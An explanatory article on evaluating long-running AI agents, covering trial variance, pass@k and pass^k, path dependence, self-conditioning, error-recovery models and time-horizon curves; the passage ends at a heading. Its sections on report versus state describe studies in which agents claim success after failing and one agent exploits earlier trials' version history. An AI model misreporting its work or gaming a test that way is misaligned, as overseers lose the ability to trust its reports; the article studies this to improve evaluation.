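# Evaluating long-horizon AI agents: path dependence, the number of trials needed, and step-level metrics as predictors of task success

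## What does an evaluation of a long-running agent measure?

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets the model act, for example by running commands, editing files, querying a database or clicking through a website. Engineers call that program the harness, or scaffold. It supplies the tools, controls how much of the past the model sees, passes error messages back, and determines when the work stops. To evaluate an agent, researchers give it tasks, let it work, and check the results. This is harder for an agent that takes tens or hundreds of actions than for a chatbot that answers one question, because the same agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time, and every attempt takes time and costs money.

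An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses. On 63 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the OpenHands harness. In PI, a sparser harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each task counted only once, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but its 19-task deficit in PI is much harder to attribute to luck.

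### One task, from first action to final test

Bug fixing in a code repository shows the parts of an evaluation clearly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes 500 such tasks, which software developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Each task comes from a real issue that programmers reported and fixed in an open-source Python project. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The benchmark is still a good illustration, but it no longer measures the strongest models well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that these models had seen some of the solutions in training and that many of the tests reject correct fixes.

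One of the issues concerns the Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that splits a long list into pages. The request is to let programmers loop over a paginator directly, page by page, which requires adding one method in the right place. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same agent, the open model Qwen3-32B in a minimal harness. In one attempt, the agent's first command searched a single file, and the harness ran the command and returned the output. Each such cycle of an action and the environment's response is called a step. The agent later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. In the other attempt, the first command searched a whole directory. The agent then read more of the code and inserted the method in the right place.

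A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt. In the 60,000 trajectories that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, agents made about 31 tool calls per trajectory. Length depends on the harness as well as the task. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed about 41 model calls per task in the PI harness and about 189 in DeepSeek Harness. Most published evidence comes from trajectories of tens of steps, so conclusions about trajectories of many hundreds of steps are usually extrapolations.

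When the agent stops, the evaluators run two sets of tests that the agent never saw. The first set, which failed on the original code, checks whether the fix works. The second set, which passed on the original code, checks whether the fix broke anything else. An attempt succeeds only if both sets pass. The Paginator attempt with the broken syntax failed, and the other one succeeded.

A trial is one independent attempt at a task from a fresh start. Without a fresh start, earlier trials can affect later ones. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Trials that share leftover data in this way are not independent, and counting them as if they were overstates the evidence.

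A benchmark run is one pass over a whole set of tasks, with one trial per task. One benchmark run on SWE-bench Verified therefore takes 500 trials and yields one score. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten benchmark runs for each of twelve configurations, which produced the 60,000 trajectories. Many papers use "run" for both a trial and a benchmark run, so "ten runs" can mean ten attempts at one task or ten passes over the whole set.

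### Report, state and grade

An agent usually finishes with a message about what it has done. A grader (a program, a model or a person) marks the state in which the agent leaves the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer-service tasks with a program that compares the final database with the single database a correct solution would produce, and checks that the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed.

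Agents often report success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed trials on the successor benchmark τ²-bench. In 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, the agent's closing message claimed that it had completed an action, but the database did not confirm this. The figure was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state, but with only one such domain, it is unclear whether the checking is the reason. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with the classification for 91.5% of a sample of 200 messages.

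The pattern holds on newer models and harder tasks. Li and colleagues read all 45 failures of the model Kimi K3 in one harness on Terminal-Bench 4. Thirty-five ended with a final report, and in every one the agent claimed to have verified all the requirements. The agents had no access to the hidden tests, so they had built their own checks and passed those. Among agents that operate robots, *RUIBench* (2026) found completion claims at the end of 82.1% of failed episodes for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex, in a set of 30 tasks. *CodeActionBench* (2026), also on robot tasks, found false success claims in 15% to 34% of failed attempts for three configurations. Some attempts in that study hit a budget limit before the agent could make any claim, so a low rate of false claims does not necessarily mean that the agent judged its own work well.

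A grader can also score the final state incorrectly. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Grading can also be too lenient. In τ-bench, an agent can break the shop's policy by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm, and still receive full marks. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two trajectories that began with the same delivery attempt, which the system rejected. One agent admitted the error and the other claimed that it had delivered the goods, but both later completed the delivery by the proper route. They received the same reward because the grader checked only the final state.

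### Four rates from one small table

The task success rate is the share of trials whose end state meets the task's goal, as judged by the grader. The step success rate is the share of individual actions judged correct, usually by comparison with a recorded reference trajectory. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used step success rate for website tasks. A step counts as correct if the model picks both the right element on the page and the right operation. Before each step, the model receives the recorded history rather than the history its own actions would have produced.

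Two further measures, pass@k and pass^k, describe repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work where customers expect the same service every time.

The data in the table below are invented. One agent attempts five tasks four times each, every trajectory has ten steps, and a reviewer compares each step with a reference trajectory.

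| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Trials passed | Steps judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 of 4 | 28 of 40 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 of 4 | 34 of 40 |
| C | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 of 4 | 33 of 40 |
| D | fail | pass | fail | fail | 1 of 4 | 29 of 40 |
| E | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 4 | 36 of 40 |
| All | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 10 of 20 | 160 of 200 |

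Each cell marked pass or fail is a trial, and each column of five trials is a benchmark run. The task success rate is 10 of 20, or 50%. The step success rate is 160 of 200, or 80%.

For pass@2 and pass^2, take each task separately and count pairs. Four trials make six possible pairs. Task C has two passes and two failures, so one pair of the six contains two passes and one contains two failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in two trials is therefore 5/6, and the chance of two successes is 1/6. The same count for every task, averaged over the five, gives

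- pass@2 = (1 + 1 + 5/6 + 1/2 + 0) / 5 = 67%
- pass^2 = (1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 33%

With k = 4, pass@k is 80% because the agent succeeds at least once on four of the five tasks, and pass^k is 20% because it succeeds every time only on Task A. For a task with c successes in n trials, pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score on each metric is the average over tasks.

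The overall success rate of 50% can't replace the counting, because the tasks differ. It would give 1 − 0.5² = 75% for pass@2 and 0.5² = 25% for pass^2, and both are wrong, since a second attempt adds nothing on Task A, which always succeeds, or on Task E, which never does. Applying the pass@2 formula to each task and averaging the results gives 62.5%, which is too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns of this bias. A task's observed failure rate is a noisy estimate, and squaring it gives too large a result on average, so the formula overstates the chance of repeated failure. These formulas are safe only when the task's success rate is known. Anthropic, for example, assumes a rate of 75% per trial, which makes the probability of three successes in a row 0.75³, or about 42%.

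The gap between the two measures is wide on real benchmarks. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. Pass@5 is relevant to someone who can pick out a good solution from five attempts, while pass^5 is relevant to someone who must rely on whatever the agent produces.

### Comparing two agents

An A/B comparison runs two agent configurations, called arms, on the same tasks and compares their success rates. The arms differ in a chosen respect, such as the model or a harness setting. In the invented table, the same agent scored 40%, 80%, 40% and 40% on four benchmark runs. An experimenter who treated Run 1 as the old version and Run 2 as the new one would report a 40-point gain even though the agent had not changed.

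The standard deviation measures this spread as the typical distance of the scores from their average. For these four runs, it is 20 points. With only five tasks, scores vary a lot between runs. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found run-to-run standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points, but one of their agents still scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% over ten runs. That gap is wider than many of the improvements that papers report.

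A confidence interval is a range around the measured value that uses the spread of results to show how uncertain the estimate is. If the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. More trials make the interval narrower. The meaning of "true value" depends on what the experimenter repeated. If they ran new trials on the same tasks, the interval applies only to this agent's performance on those tasks, not on others.

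Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. If an experiment with low power finds no difference between two agents, that is weak evidence that they perform equally well, because the experiment would probably have missed a real difference. The number of trials a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference, the spread of the results and the desired power.

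### Scarce outcomes and plentiful steps

That number is a practical problem because each outcome requires a whole trajectory. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, with a time limit of eight hours per task. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, a single pass or fail result took about 41 or 189 model calls.

Step scores are much more plentiful than outcomes. A trajectory of 189 actions provides 189 of them, and researchers can score a step against a recorded reference without running the task. But the scores from a live trajectory are not independent, because each action builds on the ones before. A more serious concern is that step scores may not measure the same thing as the outcome. In the table's invented data, Task E has the highest step score, 90%, but never succeeds because each trial contains one wrong action that makes it fail.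 The agent always succeeds at Task A by a good route that is not in the reference, so that task has the lowest step score, 70%.

Step accuracy and task completion can differ as sharply in real results. In *Mind2Web*, where tasks average about seven actions, one of the 2023 models got 52.0% of steps right but completed 5.2% of tasks. Live robot experiments in *RUIBench* support this. When the harness automatically retried failed actions, the agents completed no more tasks than before.

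## Why do identical runs of the same agent end differently?

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software that runs the model picks one. The model then uses the text so far, including that token, to calculate the next set of probabilities. If the software picks different tokens at some point in two trials, the model works from different text in each trial from then on.

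An agent acts on what it writes, so a difference between two attempts spreads to its environment, whereas with a chatbot it stays inside one answer. Bjarnason and colleagues report that the two attempts at the Django Paginator task began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They diverged at the 94th token, where one went on to propose searching for the Paginator class and the other proposed checking the Django source code. These plans mean almost the same thing, but they led to different first commands. The attempt that failed searched one file, and the one that succeeded searched a whole directory. The searches returned different text, which the harness added to the history, so the model chose its next command from a different history in each attempt.

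Agent runs are path dependent, meaning that later steps and the outcome depend on what happened earlier in the same trajectory. Earlier steps affect later ones partly through the text the model reads and partly through the environment, where a misplaced edit, for example, stays in the file until the agent repairs it.

One pair of trajectories can't show that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. The agent made many choices afterwards, and it could still have put the method in the right place after searching the single file. To measure how much the wording mattered, an experimenter would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

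### Why temperature 0 does not make trials identical

Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses tokens. At temperature 1, it samples each token according to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one. Both Paginator attempts ran at temperature 0 and ended differently, although in theory the same input should always produce the same output at that setting.

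Identical runs can end differently partly because of computer arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up a very large number of products to calculate each token's probability, and chips split this work into parallel parts whose order can vary. Servers also process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change how the chip divides the work. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. This rarely matters when one token is far more probable than the rest, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order and cause the trials to diverge.

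*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists these causes of variation at temperature 0. It also notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do not let users set the temperature.

The environment can also vary between runs. A test can time out on a busy machine, and a website can change between trials. Ripgrep, the search program in the Paginator attempts, scans files in parallel, so it can list its matches in a different order each time. When that happens, even a model that always gives the same output for the same input receives different text.

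Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much variation remains. They tested Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B that other developers had trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and in each harness used both the model's recommended temperature and temperature 0. The table shows the average task success rate ± the standard deviation across ten benchmark runs.

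| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

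Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six comparisons. The spread was larger in four of them, but these increases may be due to chance, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. An experimenter who chooses it to get repeatable results may therefore still get varied results, and from a weaker agent than the one people would use.

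Across the twelve configurations, the best and worst of the ten benchmark runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap tends to widen as the number of runs increases. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, and a hundred span about five. The standard deviation does not grow with the number of runs, so it is the better figure for planning an experiment.

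### How early trials separate, and whether length makes it worse

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories on the same task and recorded the first token that differed. In the nano-agent harness, the trajectories typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was token 5 after the shared prompt at the recommended temperature, and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32, respectively. Temperature 0 delayed the split by a few dozen tokens in trajectories many thousands of tokens long.

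Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that longer trajectories have greater variance. They inferred this from the early splits and from the way each step builds on earlier ones, but did not compare the spread of results at different trajectory lengths. The paths plausibly drift further apart over more steps, but pass-or-fail outcomes do not necessarily become more variable. The variance of a single trial with success probability p is p(1 − p). If a longer version of a task cuts the success rate from 50% to 5%, the variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, because almost every trial fails. A proper test would compare short and long tasks with similar success rates.

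Both harnesses also kept the full history of every trial. Agents that work for many hours usually have to summarize or discard old messages when the history grows too long for the model. A summary could remove a mistake and make two trials more alike, or it could drop a detail that one of them needs. Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect of such summaries to future work.

### Which decisions differ

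Almost any two trials differ in their wording, so finding the first different token is little help in identifying which decisions matter. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) looked for the first different decision instead. They studied a deployed agent that answers questions about software products by searching the documentation. The agent decides what to search for, how many searches to make and when to stop. They ran it ten times on each of 739 questions, with the same model, tools, documents and settings.

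The agent found the correct page in 61.5% of trials. It found the page at least once in ten trials for 69.4% of questions and all ten times for 50.9%, so the outcome varied between trials for 18.5% of questions. Each trial involved only a few rounds of search, which shows that an agent can be inconsistent even on short tasks.

Gupta and colleagues then compared the ten answers to each question in pairs. A model judge classified 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, as differing in content. In 43.9% of these, the agent's behavior first differed in how it searched. The most common single difference, in 20.1% of the pairs, was the number of searches the agent launched at once in the first round. For example, when asked about usage reporting in one product, the agent made four searches in one trial, including one about audit logs, and three narrower searches in another. In 18.0% of the pairs,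 the agent searched the same way both times and only the final text differed. In 185 of these pairs, the two answers contradicted each other on a matter of fact.

These percentages show where the trials first differed, but that first difference may not have caused the different answers. Gupta and colleagues excluded pairs with equivalent answers, so there is no figure for how often the number of searches differed in those pairs. If it differed just as often, the number of searches would explain very little about why the answers differed. Gupta and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with a fixed number of searches, which would settle the question.

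Rabanser and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran each of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA five times. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants that have to browse the web and work with files. They compared trajectories by how often each type of action occurred and by the order of the actions. If an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one trial, and reads, searches, edits and tests in another, the mix of actions is identical, so the trials score 1 for consistency of mix. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in four positions, so they score 0.5 for consistency of order.

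Across runs, the agents were much more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions. Some of this gap comes from the measures themselves, because any difference in the mix also changes the sequence, so the order score can never be higher than the mix score. But the gap was large, which suggests that the agents mostly took the same actions in each run but in a different order.

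More capable models were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The amount of computation also varied widely between trials of the same task, especially on GAIA, so identical trials can reach the same result with different amounts of computation.

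### When errors lead to more errors

A mistake can make the rest of a task harder. Once the Paginator file contains a syntax error, every test that uses the file fails until someone repairs it, and a human programmer would face the same problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) identified a separate effect, which it calls self-conditioning. A model makes more errors when its history contains its own earlier errors, even if the remaining work is no harder.

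One experiment used a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

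The models also became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. The decline could have come from the longer history or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

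With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect on turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. But their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose. The experimenters changed the errors and kept the length the same, so this is good evidence that the errors caused the decline, at least on this task.

Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct results may make a model less likely to continue patterns in the text. Alternatively, the models' earlier reasoning may not have affected later answers because it was no longer in the history. The experiment does not show which explanation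 is right. This matters for agents because an agent's history is full of its own commands and their results, even if the harness deletes the reasoning behind them.

Deleting older turns reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning. This works for a running total, where only the latest total matters, but an agent fixing software may need something it read fifty steps earlier. Telling the models to check their earlier work was less effective. The checks took up space in the history, and the models made mistakes in them too.

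The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed trajectories and estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. However, an agent may also repeat a mistake because it does not know how to solve the task, and we can't tell from a failed trajectory which explanation is correct. Many leading models now reason before they act, so the 2025 results from models without reasoning may not apply to them.

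Where self-conditioning occurs, it makes the outcomes of identical trials vary more. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent takes 100 steps and has a 5% chance of error at each. If the errors are independent, the number of errors per trial has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Now suppose early luck splits the trials into two equal groups, one with an error rate of 2% and the other with 8%. The average is still five errors, but the standard deviation rises to about 3.7. The spread also increases with other numbers, as long as early errors raise the later error rate.

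### Twelve hours of research and a year of business

Few researchers have repeated trials that last for many hours. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 25 scientific tasks and asked them to improve on the best published machine-learning model for each. Each trial allowed 12 hours and eight high-end processors. The average improvement ranged from 4.4% for Codex to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhong and colleagues do not treat these averages as a ranking, because long trajectories vary from run to run.

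In one of their examples, a task that involved detecting cones in images of Mars, Claude Opus replaced the original detection model with a more suitable one, which raised the accuracy score from 16.5 to 30.4. But the agents tended to settle quickly into small adjustments of their existing approach. An agent that does not think of such a replacement early may therefore spend most of its 12 hours refining an inferior method. The result of a long trial would then depend heavily on a few early decisions, though this is an inference from how the agents behaved.

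The longest trajectories with published repeats come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. *Vending-Bench* reported large differences between trials of the same model. Every model had some trials that went badly wrong, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Some agents fell into long loops of irrelevant behavior and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can take in) filled up, so a lack of memory does not seem to explain them.

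The current version runs for a simulated year. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) gives its length as 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is how much money the agent has at the end.

The leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives averages over five trials. GPT-6 Astra made $15,515 ± $1,074, Claude Opus 5 made $11,182 ± $2,094, and Claude Opus 4.7 made $10,937 ± $1,181. The $245 gap between the two Claude models is much smaller than the spread, so these trials do not show which of them is better.

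Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models in September, with six trials each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. The company remarks that Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, but the $1,947 difference could easily be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations between trials, and Opus 5.5 varies about as much as Opus 5, then two equally good models would differ by at least this much in more than one comparison in ten. If the ± figures are the uncertainty of the averages, the trials vary even more and the evidence for a real difference is weaker.

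### When different paths lead to the same result

Trials can take different paths and still end in the same result. In the documentation study, about three quarters of the pairs of answers were equivalent in content, though the wording often differed considerably. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports similar stability in a small coding agent, based on eight trials on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed all eight trials on 83 tasks and passed all eight on 10. The other 35 tasks (27%) had mixed results, so all the observed variation in the agent's total score came from them.

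A stronger agent on different tasks had a similar share of mixed results. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things such as schedules and deliveries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the Claude Code harness, attempted 107 tasks three times each. It solved 14 tasks in all three trials, 33 in one or two, and 60 in none. Three trials probably understate the share of tasks with mixed results, because an agent that solves a task 90% of the time will usually solve it three times in a row. The researchers picked one of the three runs because its results were close to their main results, so the three are not a random sample.

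These results suggest that the path matters most on tasks at the edge of an agent's ability. Many paths lead to a correct solution when a task is easy, and none do when it is far too hard. A better agent will have a different set of borderline tasks, so its scores may vary more or less than the old agent's.

Whether a mistake does lasting harm also depends on the environment. The misplaced Paginator method would have been harmless if the agent had noticed the syntax error and moved the method, because the tests check only the finished code. But a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to reverse. In Vending-Bench, an agent can run the business well after a bad purchase, but the lost money still reduces its final balance.

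## How does the chance of success change as a task gets longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, so its success rate depends heavily on whether it can repair them. The simplest model ignores repair and assumes that a task has N steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each step succeeds with the same probability p regardless of what came before. The agent then completes the first two steps with probability p × p, and all N with probability p^N.

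| Steps | 99% per step | 99.5% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

With a 99% success rate per step, the chance of completing the task falls below one half at 69 steps. At 200 steps it is 13%, and raising the per-step rate to 99.5% increases it to 37%.

This sensitivity makes p^N a poor predictor even if every assumption holds. Suppose a researcher checks 1,500 independent steps and finds 99% of them correct. The predicted success rate over 200 steps is then about 13%, but the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 98.5% to 99.5%, which puts the prediction anywhere from 5% to 37%. The researcher would have to check about 31,000 steps to narrow that range to within three percentage points of 13%.

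Checking more steps does not correct for errors in the checks. If a reviewer wrongly rejects one in every 200 good steps, a true per-step success rate of 99.5% will look like about 99%, and the predicted chance of completing a 200-step task will fall from 37% to 13%. Few human or machine reviewers judge single steps that accurately.

### Unequal steps, dependent errors and recovery

Real steps differ in difficulty. If they are independent, the chance of completing the task is the product of the steps' success probabilities. For a given average step rate, this product is highest when all the steps are equally likely to succeed. Suppose that 196 of 200 steps always succeed and the other four succeed half the time. The average step rate is still 99%, but the agent completes the task in about 6% of trials (0.5⁴), compared with 13% if every step had a 99% chance of success (0.99²⁰⁰).

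Steps can also depend on each other, which can push the success rate above or below p^N. For two steps, the probability that both succeed is p² plus their covariance, which is positive if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Clustered errors can therefore raise the success rate, because they fall in fewer trials. In the earlier self-conditioning example of 100 steps with a 5% error rate, 0.6% of trials are free of errors if errors are independent. If half the trials instead have an error rate of 2% and the other half 8%, 6.6% are free of errors.

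When errors are spread evenly over the trials, the success rate is lower than p^N predicts. In Task E of the first section's invented table, the agent took one wrong action in every ten-step trial, so p^N predicts a success rate of 0.9^10, or 35%, but the agent never succeeded.

If a single error is fatal, only the first one matters. The useful quantity is then the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If λ₁ is the hazard at the first step, λ₂ at the second, and so on, the chance of surviving N steps is

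(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

This formula does not require equal or independent steps. It reduces to p^N when the hazard is the same at every step.

However, most agents can recover from at least some errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model of recovery. A trial is in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or failed for good. At each step, a clean trial becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated trial becomes clean again with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

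Wang and colleagues use illustrative rather than measured values of 3% for q and 5% for b. After one step, 97% of trials are clean and 3% are contaminated. If the agent never repairs errors (r = 0), the clean share after two steps is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1%. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, some contaminated trials become clean again, and the share is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25, or 94.8%. The gap is tiny at first but very large after 100 steps.

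| Chance of repair per step (r) | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 5% | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |

All three agents introduce errors at the same rate, so an evaluator who knew only that rate could not tell them apart. Without repair, the share of trials that end clean is 0.97^100, or about 5%, as in the simplest model. When r is 25%, an error has a 25/30, or 83%, chance of being repaired before it becomes fatal, and more than half the trials end clean.

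The value of r is hard to estimate for real agents. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed trajectories of multi-agent systems, most of them tens of steps long or shorter. The error that led to the failure typically occurred in the first fifth of the trajectory. In 68 of the 95, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the trajectory ended, but an agent acted on it in only seven, and none of those responses fully removed the error.

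This suggests a low r, but the sample contains only failures. It excludes trajectories in which an agent repaired an error and went on to succeed, so the true repair rate must be higher than the sample suggests. Both q and r may also change during a trial. Where self-conditioning occurs, for example, an error makes further errors more likely.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Step counts are an awkward measure of task length when agents need very different numbers of steps for the same task. Kwa, West and colleagues (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025) measured a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Their 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, range from identifying a file by its name, which takes three seconds, to projects that take eight hours or more. They timed professionals on most of the tasks and ran each agent about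 eight times per task.

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a probability of 50%. To find it, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The success rate is 1/2 when t equals h. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. That figure is human time, and an agent may take much more or less time than a person.

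Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, and there were too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

Data are scarcest for long tasks. METR, the research organization that ran the study, later expanded the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. According to METR (2026), only five of these 31 have measured human completion times.

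Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that success rates fall on longer tasks because an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the p^N model with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

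A constant hazard also determines the horizon for every other success rate from the 50% horizon, h. The 80% horizon is the length t at which 0.5^(t/h) = 0.8, which gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25 rather than 0.32. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

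If the model is right, it suggests that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering. People did not fit this pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard therefore predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. He fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail:

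success rate = exp(−(t / s)^κ)

The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant over time if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people.

These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. A declining hazard raises the predicted success rate on tasks longer than the agent's horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. With a one-hour horizon and κ at 0.6, an agent would complete 35% of two-hour tasks rather than 25%, and 84% of six-minute tasks rather than 93%.

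The choice of curve matters most for users who need high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and the curve of Kwa and colleagues fit the data about equally well, and each fit better for seven models. But as Ord points out, the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. A good fit around 50% success is therefore weak evidence about the 99% horizon.

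### How a mix of tasks can imitate a declining hazard

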